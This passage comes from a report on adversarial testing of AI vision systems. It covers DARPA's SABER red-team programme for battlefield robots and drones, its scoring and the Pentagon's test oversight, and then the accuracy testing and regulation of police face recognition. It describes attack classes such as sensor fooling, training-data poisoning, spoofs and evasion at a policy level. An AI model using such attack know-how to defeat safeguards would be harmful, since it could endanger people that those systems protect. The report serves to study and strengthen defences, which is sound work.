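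$$\frac{60}{1 + (6-1)\times 0.5} \approx 17$$

independent trials, and the upper bound is about 16% instead of 5%. Testers would learn more from 60 flights on 60 different days, but that would take much longer.

Even a perfect test of this kind covers only the attacks and conditions that the testers tried. The formula treats each trial as a random draw from the situations the system will face, but an opponent doesn't choose attacks at random. If the opponent tries 50 new patterns on a similar model, and each has a 2% chance of working well, the chance of finding at least one that does is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%. The opponent can then use that pattern every time, and the testers' 60 failed attacks with older patterns put no upper limit on how often it will succeed.

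A red team that designs new attacks gives better evidence, since it searches for weaknesses as an opponent would. But if the team finds none, it is hard to quantify how much that shows. The team may have been unskilled or short of time, and an opponent may later have better tools.

### SABER's two exercises

DARPA's SABER programme is meant to build such a red team for the Pentagon. DARPA says it started the programme because the security risks of battlefield AI in operations "remain largely unknown". The call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats earlier research as an upper bound on what attacks can do and leaves open whether attacks come near that bound in practice.

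SABER's programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people had concentrated too much on the model. An opponent could also tamper with the surroundings, the sensors, the training data or the links between them. The programme plans to test all of these on two kinds of machine that other teams have already developed. The details in this table come from the call for proposals and slides by Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*.

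| | Ground exercise | Drone exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain | Rotary-wing drone on a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Likely sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Ordinary camera, possibly a thermal one |
| Movement | Fairly predictable paths | Can approach from any direction |
| Red team's aim | Lower the vehicle's average speed | Make more missions fail |

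The ground exercise could provide some of the missing evidence on sensor fusion. When asked whether fooling one sensor would be enough, DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team would have to consider several. A drone with only an ordinary camera would be a much easier target.

Under the call for proposals, the red team will get no passwords, model weights or planted weaknesses in advance. The later answers describe a wider range of access, with white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" tests. "Hidden-box" appears to mean no access to the model at all. Comparing these levels on the same machine would show how much secrecy protects it. RAND could measure this only on a small image classifier.

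In SABER's exercises, the red team has to attack through the AI. It may break into a computer to steal a model's weights, but it may not simply take over the steering. The exercises will therefore leave out some threats, such as an opponent jamming a drone or shooting it down. They will cover poisoned training data, how easily the defenders notice an attack, and how attacks affect the decisions of a person supervising the machine. The programme does not include making the machines more robust, but their developers will get feedback.

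### How SABER keeps score

Bastian's slides define the red team's effectiveness as

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}, \qquad P = \frac{N}{B}$$

$B$ is the machine's normal performance and $N$ is its performance under attack. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a standard scale. The weights $\theta$ add up to one and set how much each part counts. Suppose a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 12 km/h under attack, so $P$ is 0.6. If $T$ is 0.5, $C$ is 0.4 and the three weights are equal, $R$ is 2.

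Each exercise has four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, and the result sets the baseline. In the next three, the red team is supposed to beat that baseline by 10%, then 20%, then 40%.

The score can rise without the red team doing more harm. In the example, if the red team cuts $T$ to 0.25 and $C$ to 0.22, $R$ rises to 2.8, which meets the 40% target even though the vehicle is no slower than before. Cheaper and quicker attacks matter in a war, but a commander would want to see the three parts of the score separately. Some of any improvement may also come from practice, because the red team will have had months to get used to the machine.

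The slides list $N$ for the drones as the mission failure rate. That definition would make the score fall as the attacks got better, so the formula makes sense only if $N$ is the mission success rate under attack.

DARPA plans for each experiment to last at least seven days. If a drone flew ten missions a day and the team divided the 70 missions equally among four levels of access, each level would get 17 or 18 missions. Even if every attack failed, the upper bound on the attacks' success rate at each level would be about 16%. The experiments are therefore more likely to reveal serious weaknesses than to prove that a machine is safe.

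### Awards and results so far

Three awards are public, worth about $12.6 million altogether:

- Lockheed Martin received \$4,699,075 on 1 February 2026, according to a copy of the official notice on BidPulsar, a procurement website.
- BAE Systems received \$3.9 million in the same month, as reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).
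- The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, \$4 million contract in May, under which it is developing physical attacks and will take part in field tests.

The programme should last 24 months, with four months of preparation, nine for each of the two exercises and two to finish. The procurement site HigherGov lists BAE's contract as running from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. If the exercises follow that calendar, the ground experiments fall at the end of June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone exercise starts in March 2027. The first two ground experiments may already have taken place.

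No results appear to be public. Participants need a security clearance for the exercises and DARPA's approval to publish, so detailed results may never come out. The secrecy makes sense because a description of a successful attack could help an opponent.

### What the rules say about adversaries

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that the core of the directive stayed the same. The 2023 text requires testing to ensure that these weapons work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

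"Adaptive" implies that testers should try new attacks as well as known ones. But the directive sets no number of trials and no maximum success rate for an attack, and people can disagree about what is "practicable". The directive applies to weapon systems, so software that only marks trucks for an analyst may not need the senior review, even if the analyst's report leads to a strike.

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence policy published in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons. It applies the ministry's principle that AI-enabled systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". "Demonstrably" means that whoever wants to use a system must prove it meets this standard, but the principle doesn't specify which attacks the system must withstand.

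NATO's 2021 principles call for AI to be tested and assured within well-defined uses throughout its life. The alliance's AI strategy, also from 2021, says that members must strive to protect AI from "manipulation, interference, or sabotage". Members share these commitments, but each still approves its own weapons. None of these texts shows how often British or other allied testers try to fool a vision system, or how often they succeed.

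There is more public evidence about American practice, and it points to a gap between requirements and ability. A Pentagon guidebook sets out six phases of testing for ordinary computer security, from understanding the requirements to simulating an adversary's attack. Bastian compares this with AI security, for which he lists only partial versions of the first three phases. The Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, but three months later Bastian's slides still described military AI red teams as lacking a suitable testing ground, adequate tools and proper accreditation guidelines.

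On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but there appears to have been no public announcement of a new version. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum's aims include removing barriers to rapid deployment and ensuring that AI is reliable and robust. How the new directive balances these two aims will depend partly on definitions. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions need only an update, but also that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

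### A smaller test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, one of SABER's partners, independently checks whether new US weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He also ended its contractor support. He wrote in his memo that the office had redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery.

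The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted authorised civilian posts instead of people and found a cut from 126 to 30. Staffing had risen to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in one year. The staffing cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing or been cancelled.

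According to GAO, staff reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, which they would need to judge attacks on radar or radio detectors. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects in a fast-track programme. Some staff feared the services could use the programme to avoid tests required by law. GAO warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify one that had. The services also have their own test teams.

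The office that oversees responsible use of AI is also understaffed. In February 2026 it had filled three of its ten posts for that work, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office's working council, where different parts of the military could share problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

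This testing has also become harder for outsiders to check. By August 2026 the test office had put its annual reports, including some that had been public for years, behind a login for holders of a Pentagon access card. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of US weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That is a reasonable argument for keeping secret a pattern that still fools a detector in service, but a weaker one for withdrawing old reports, which anyone could have copied already. Two Democrats in Congress have demanded an explanation.

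### Field now or test first

Hegseth argues that delay is dangerous too. He has said that the Pentagon means "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", and in September 2026 that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. This argument is especially strong for vision models because an opponent can repaint a truck in a day, and a model in use can provide pictures of the new paint for retraining.

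Suppose 100 hostile drones attack each month. The present equipment misses 60 of them, and a new detector would miss 30. Another six months of testing would reduce its misses to 20. Using the new detector immediately would avoid 180 misses during those six months. The better-tested version would then miss ten fewer a month than the early one, so it would take 18 months to make up the difference, and longer if updates improved the early version in the meantime.

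If an opponent finds a trick that makes the new detector miss 90 drones a month, defenders who have retired the old equipment will miss 30 more each month than they would have with it. If they don't discover the trick for six months, the extra misses cancel the early gain of 180 drones. Rapid updates therefore help only if someone is looking for failures, which takes the kind of staff that the Pentagon has been cutting.

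These sums also leave out people hit by mistake. In a letter to Hegseth about the planned update of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks to US and allied forces if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, envisages systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If people review less, testers will need stronger evidence that the model can't easily be fooled, because reviewers will catch fewer of its false alarms.

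A Pentagon memo on counter-drone systems aims to speed up approval. According to a press release republished by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, reuse test data from comparable cases, and consider temporary or conditional approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk. They must also explain any refusal in writing. The release mentions no such duty for approvals, so an official with doubts may find it easier to approve. The release also says that the memo does not authorise any compromise on safety. Hegseth issued a corrected version of the memo in November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

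Conditional approval could work well for a detector that only alerts people, if the conditions include monitoring and an expiry date. It is much riskier for a weapon that finishes its attack after losing contact with the operator.

Reusing test data is harder to justify for a model that changes every few weeks. Under the memo, the services don't repeat a weapons safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If officials count a retrained detector as the same configuration, the new weights may go untested against an adversary. If they count every retraining as a material change, a review could take longer than the time between updates. An army could avoid both problems by automatically running all its known attacks on every new version and bringing in a red team at regular intervals, but it would need people to keep adding new attacks.

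The organisation that does this testing may also change. Hegseth has ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, with a new way of buying equipment that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A Senate bill would create a similar command with authority to run its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such a command would know the equipment well and could test updates quickly, but it would be judging machines it exists to promote, while the independent office has fewer people to check its work.

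## How police systems are tested and regulated

Police forces usually buy face recognition as a finished product, so they depend on tests by developers, government laboratories or universities. Most of these tests measure accuracy on people who are not trying to avoid a match. Laboratories also test whether software can detect masks and replayed pictures, but these tests matter more for phones and border gates than for street cameras.

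### What the main tests leave out

In NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, developers submit software and NIST runs it on large collections of stored photographs. Most of the people photographed had posed for a visa or custody photograph or were passing through a border, and they had no reason to try to fool the software. NIST tests the version the developer sends, which may not be the one a police force later buys. In 2023 NIST separated this evaluation from its work on face analysis, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?* The spoof and morph tests described earlier belong to the face analysis programme, so a developer can rank highly for recognition without taking either test.

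Vendors use the rankings in their advertising. ROC (2025), an American developer, cited its results as proof that its software suits border checks and "massive investigative searches". London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST's results that they had a good algorithm but wanted to find out how it performed in operational use, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). They therefore commissioned further tests from the National Physical Laboratory.

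ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard, sets out how to test and report on spoof detection. Testers present fakes to the sensor and count how many the software accepts as real, then count how many real people it rejects. They must report each type of fake separately, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a laboratory presents five types of fake 100 times each, and the software accepts 20 of one type and none of the others, the average error rate is 4%, but an attacker would choose the type that works 20% of the time. The standard sets no pass mark and doesn't cover the security of the whole system, so a certificate is only informative if the buyer knows which fakes the laboratory tried.

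| Test | Does anyone try to fool the system? | Is it the version in use? | Are the settings those in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition evaluation | No | Only if the force buys the version submitted | No, NIST sets thresholds that allow it to compare developers |
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 spoof test | Yes, with fakes the laboratory chooses | Only if the vendor has not changed it since | Only if the buyer keeps them |
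| National Physical Laboratory, stored photographs | No | Yes, when the laboratory tested it | Several thresholds, but mostly good pictures |
| National Physical Laboratory, street video | No | The force has to check | A threshold some forces use, on video from 2022 |

### A score that depends on the threshold

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software then running on the Police National Database, which forces across the UK use to search for suspects. The test used pictures of 401 actors and police cadets and placed a reference photograph of each among about 180,000 custody photographs. With no minimum match score, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.9%.

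In all of those searches, the person was in the database. If the culprit isn't in it, a search without a threshold still returns a list of candidates, and everyone on that list is the wrong person. A threshold of 0.9 stopped all false matches in the test, but the software then found only 91.9% of the people it should have found. At 0.8, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database produced a false match 9.9% of the time. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 0.04% for White people.

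The pictures were also easier to match than many that detectives have to use. The eyes were about 200 pixels apart, and photographers replaced many of the blurred pictures. The laboratory warns that forces may need to adjust the threshold for pictures of different quality. It did not test whether officers would reject the false matches.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* on 5 December 2025. In the statement, a deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office replied that trained users had always checked the results by hand, and that it had bought a replacement algorithm. Police forces can start using it in 2027.

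### Two tests of one vendor's system

Essex Police bought a live face recognition system that uses an algorithm from the Israeli company Corsight. During procurement, the supplier provided NIST and US Department of Homeland Security results from July 2022 as evidence about equality, according to Essex Police (2026). The force also said it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, campaigners at Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from a test of another company's algorithm. Developers calculate scores differently, so 0.6 on one system may be much stricter than 0.6 on another.

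Two later studies tested Corsight's software directly. In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory ran the software on video of the same 401 people walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022. At a threshold of 55 (0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1), the software recognised them on 89% of their walks. The laboratory estimated one false alert per 5,700 faces with a watchlist of 18,000.

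The second study, by Cambridge University, tested the system Essex had deployed on paid actors. Biometric Update reports that, at the same threshold, the system found only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. If that rate held on the street, the cameras would miss about half of the wanted people who passed them, even if nobody tried to hide.

The reason the results differ so much is unclear. The studies used different video and may have used different versions of the software. In the laboratory's test, the rate varied only from 84% to 93% between filming days, but all five days were bright and sunny. Its watchlist photographs were also taken on the same day as the video, whereas custody photographs can be years old. The Cambridge result is more relevant to a force that wants to know how many people its own cameras miss.

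Neither figure measures resistance to evasion. The National Physical Laboratory told its subjects to walk normally and not look down at their phones. It accepts that some people in a real crowd avoid showing their faces, but its test covered only faces that the system processed. Some subjects wore hats and sunglasses because of the weather, but the laboratory gives no separate results for them.

The false alert rates are also uncertain. At a threshold of 55, all seven false alerts came from three people. The laboratory called the algorithm equitable at this threshold because differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant, but it also said there were too few alerts to reveal such differences. At a threshold of 63, there were no false alerts in 3,988 walks, and the laboratory estimated a rate below one in 20,000 for a watchlist of 18,000. By the rule for runs of failed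 trials explained earlier, that many walks can only support a limit of about one in 13,000, and repeated walks by the same person weaken that limit further.

Essex Police paused deployments after receiving the Cambridge report and later resumed them. A company then claimed in an announcement that there had been 57 arrests and no false matches in 353,000 scans, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Those figures don't show how many wanted people walked past undetected.

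### How well people catch wrong matches

Forces rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. Kent Police require an officer to assess each live alert, considering the person, the system and the surroundings. For searches of stored photographs, IDEMIA (2025), a French vendor, describes a forensic examiner who compares the submitted picture with each candidate. The US Department of Justice advises agencies to set a minimum score for candidates and to consider whether showing the scores will bias the person checking them.

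An untrained reviewer is probably not a strong safeguard. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked people to find a matching face in lists produced by a passport system. Participants erred in more than half of the cases involving adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist face examiners did 20 percentage points better. Training and selection therefore seem to matter more than practice.

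Some evidence also comes from live police trials. In their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Fussey and Murray (2019) analysed 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, 14 of whom were the wrong person. Even if all 16 rejections were correct, officers caught only 16 of the 30 known errors, or 53%. The sample is small and the software is now old. Newer software makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes may involve closer lookalikes, which are harder for a person to reject.

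An attentive officer should notice if a printed pattern makes the software match two people who look nothing alike, but a morph is harder to catch.

### Picture rules, logs and audits

A force can refuse to search with a picture that is too small, dark or blurred. This reduces ordinary errors, but a manipulated picture can be clear, so the force also needs to know where the picture came from, as the fake ID in the Lipps case showed. The ICO has told forces to obtain pictures from "appropriate sources", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

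An investigator can reconstruct a face recognition search from its logs only if they include the original picture, the software version, the match threshold, the candidates and the reviewer's reasons. Without the version and threshold, it may be impossible to tell whether a wrong match came from an ordinary error or an altered picture.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited five police forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, including better logs, standards for picture quality and regular accuracy checks. The forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. Greater Manchester Police had no policy for searching the national database. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* concludes that significant improvements are still needed.

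A later audit of the Metropolitan Police produced 29 recommendations, and the three urgent ones all concerned searches of stored pictures, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The force did not refresh its training on live face recognition or officially record who had completed it, which makes it harder to rely on human review as a safeguard.

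The ICO's auditors mainly inspect records, interview staff and watch demonstrations. These checks can show whether a force follows its procedures, but not whether someone could fool the cameras.

### Detroit's enforceable rules

In June 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match. The agreement prohibits police from arresting someone solely because of a face recognition result. They also cannot show a witness a lineup based on such a result unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*. The lineup rule matters because a witness can also mistake an innocent lookalike for the culprit.

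The rules also require training and an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the rules for four years, until 2028, which makes them stronger than an ordinary department policy. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), the aim is to stop police from obtaining warrants by relying on a match without supporting evidence.

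Detroit police ran 28 face recognition searches in 2024, according to *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down* (Lengel, 2026). They ran nine in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. That implies about 100 searches in 2023. In April 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete, but could not immediately provide a summary of its findings. Fewer searches leave less room for mistakes, but the drop doesn't show whether police followed the rules in the searches they did run. The rules also don't address evasion.

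### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act (2024) has restricted live face recognition by police in public places since 2 February 2025. Police may use it only to search for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. A country that wants its police to use these exceptions must pass its own law allowing them.

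Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include most police face recognition, to protect them against deliberate attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the protection must cover poisoned training data, tampered pretrained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no maximum success rate for an attack. The Act lets developers of face recognition assess their own systems if they fully follow the relevant EU standards, so the system a police force uses may not have been independently tested against attacks.

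Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but EU or national lawmakers who consider this disproportionate can exempt police.

The duties in Articles 14 and 15 do not yet apply to police face recognition. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The ban in Article 5 remains in force.

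The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 15 doesn't apply to a drone detector that an army uses to find trucks. If police later use the same detector, the exclusion no longer covers it, and the Article 15 duties may apply, depending on the detector's purpose.

### UK and US rules

No single law governs British police use of face recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, calls the existing requirements a "vast patchwork". The government plans a specific law, a binding code of practice and an independent watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. The rules would also cover other public bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

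The plans require independent tests for bias by age, sex or race, but the announcement doesn't mention tests of deliberate manipulation. The government had not introduced the bill by 17 November. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked who would decide whether a technology works. He had also seen forces use live face recognition in different ways. Until Parliament passes a law, forces work under data protection, equality and human rights law, and police guidance that suggests a limit of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces.

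The United States has no general federal law on police face recognition, and state and city rules vary widely. In 2019, San Francisco barred city departments from using it. Washington State's 2020 law requires agencies to test a system in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects, and bars police from treating a match as the sole basis for probable cause. A Virginia law that took effect in 2022 requires an algorithm to find at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test.

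Virginia's rule may be less strict than it sounds, because a system's score depends on the threshold. In the British test of stored photographs, Cognitec's software would have met a 98% requirement with no threshold but failed it at a threshold of 0.9. NIST scores also come from people who were not trying to evade recognition, though an agency could ask people to try in Washington's operational test.

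### Who tests for manipulation?

When a police force buys a finished product, no one appears to be routinely responsible for trying to fool it before officers use it. Vendors may commission spoof tests, but they mostly publicise rankings, arrests and low false alert rates. Forces publish deployments and alerts, and regulators publish audits of procedures. Unusually, Essex Police published a study that found their system missed almost half of the people it was meant to find. None of these publications shows how often deliberate attempts to evade a police camera succeed.

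Article 15 may eventually help police forces outside the EU too, because a vendor that has gathered evidence for European buyers could show it to others. A buyer could already ask which attacks the vendor tried, on which version of the system and at what threshold. It could also make an independent test a condition of the contract.

A force could also run a simple test itself by enrolling 100 volunteers, asking half to walk past the cameras normally and half to try to avoid recognition with ordinary clothing, and comparing how many the system recognises in each group. If the rate fell from 89% to 60%, the difference would be about three and a half times the typical variation due to chance. The test would show how much the methods people are most likely to use reduce recognition, but it would not measure resistance to patterns computed to defeat the system.
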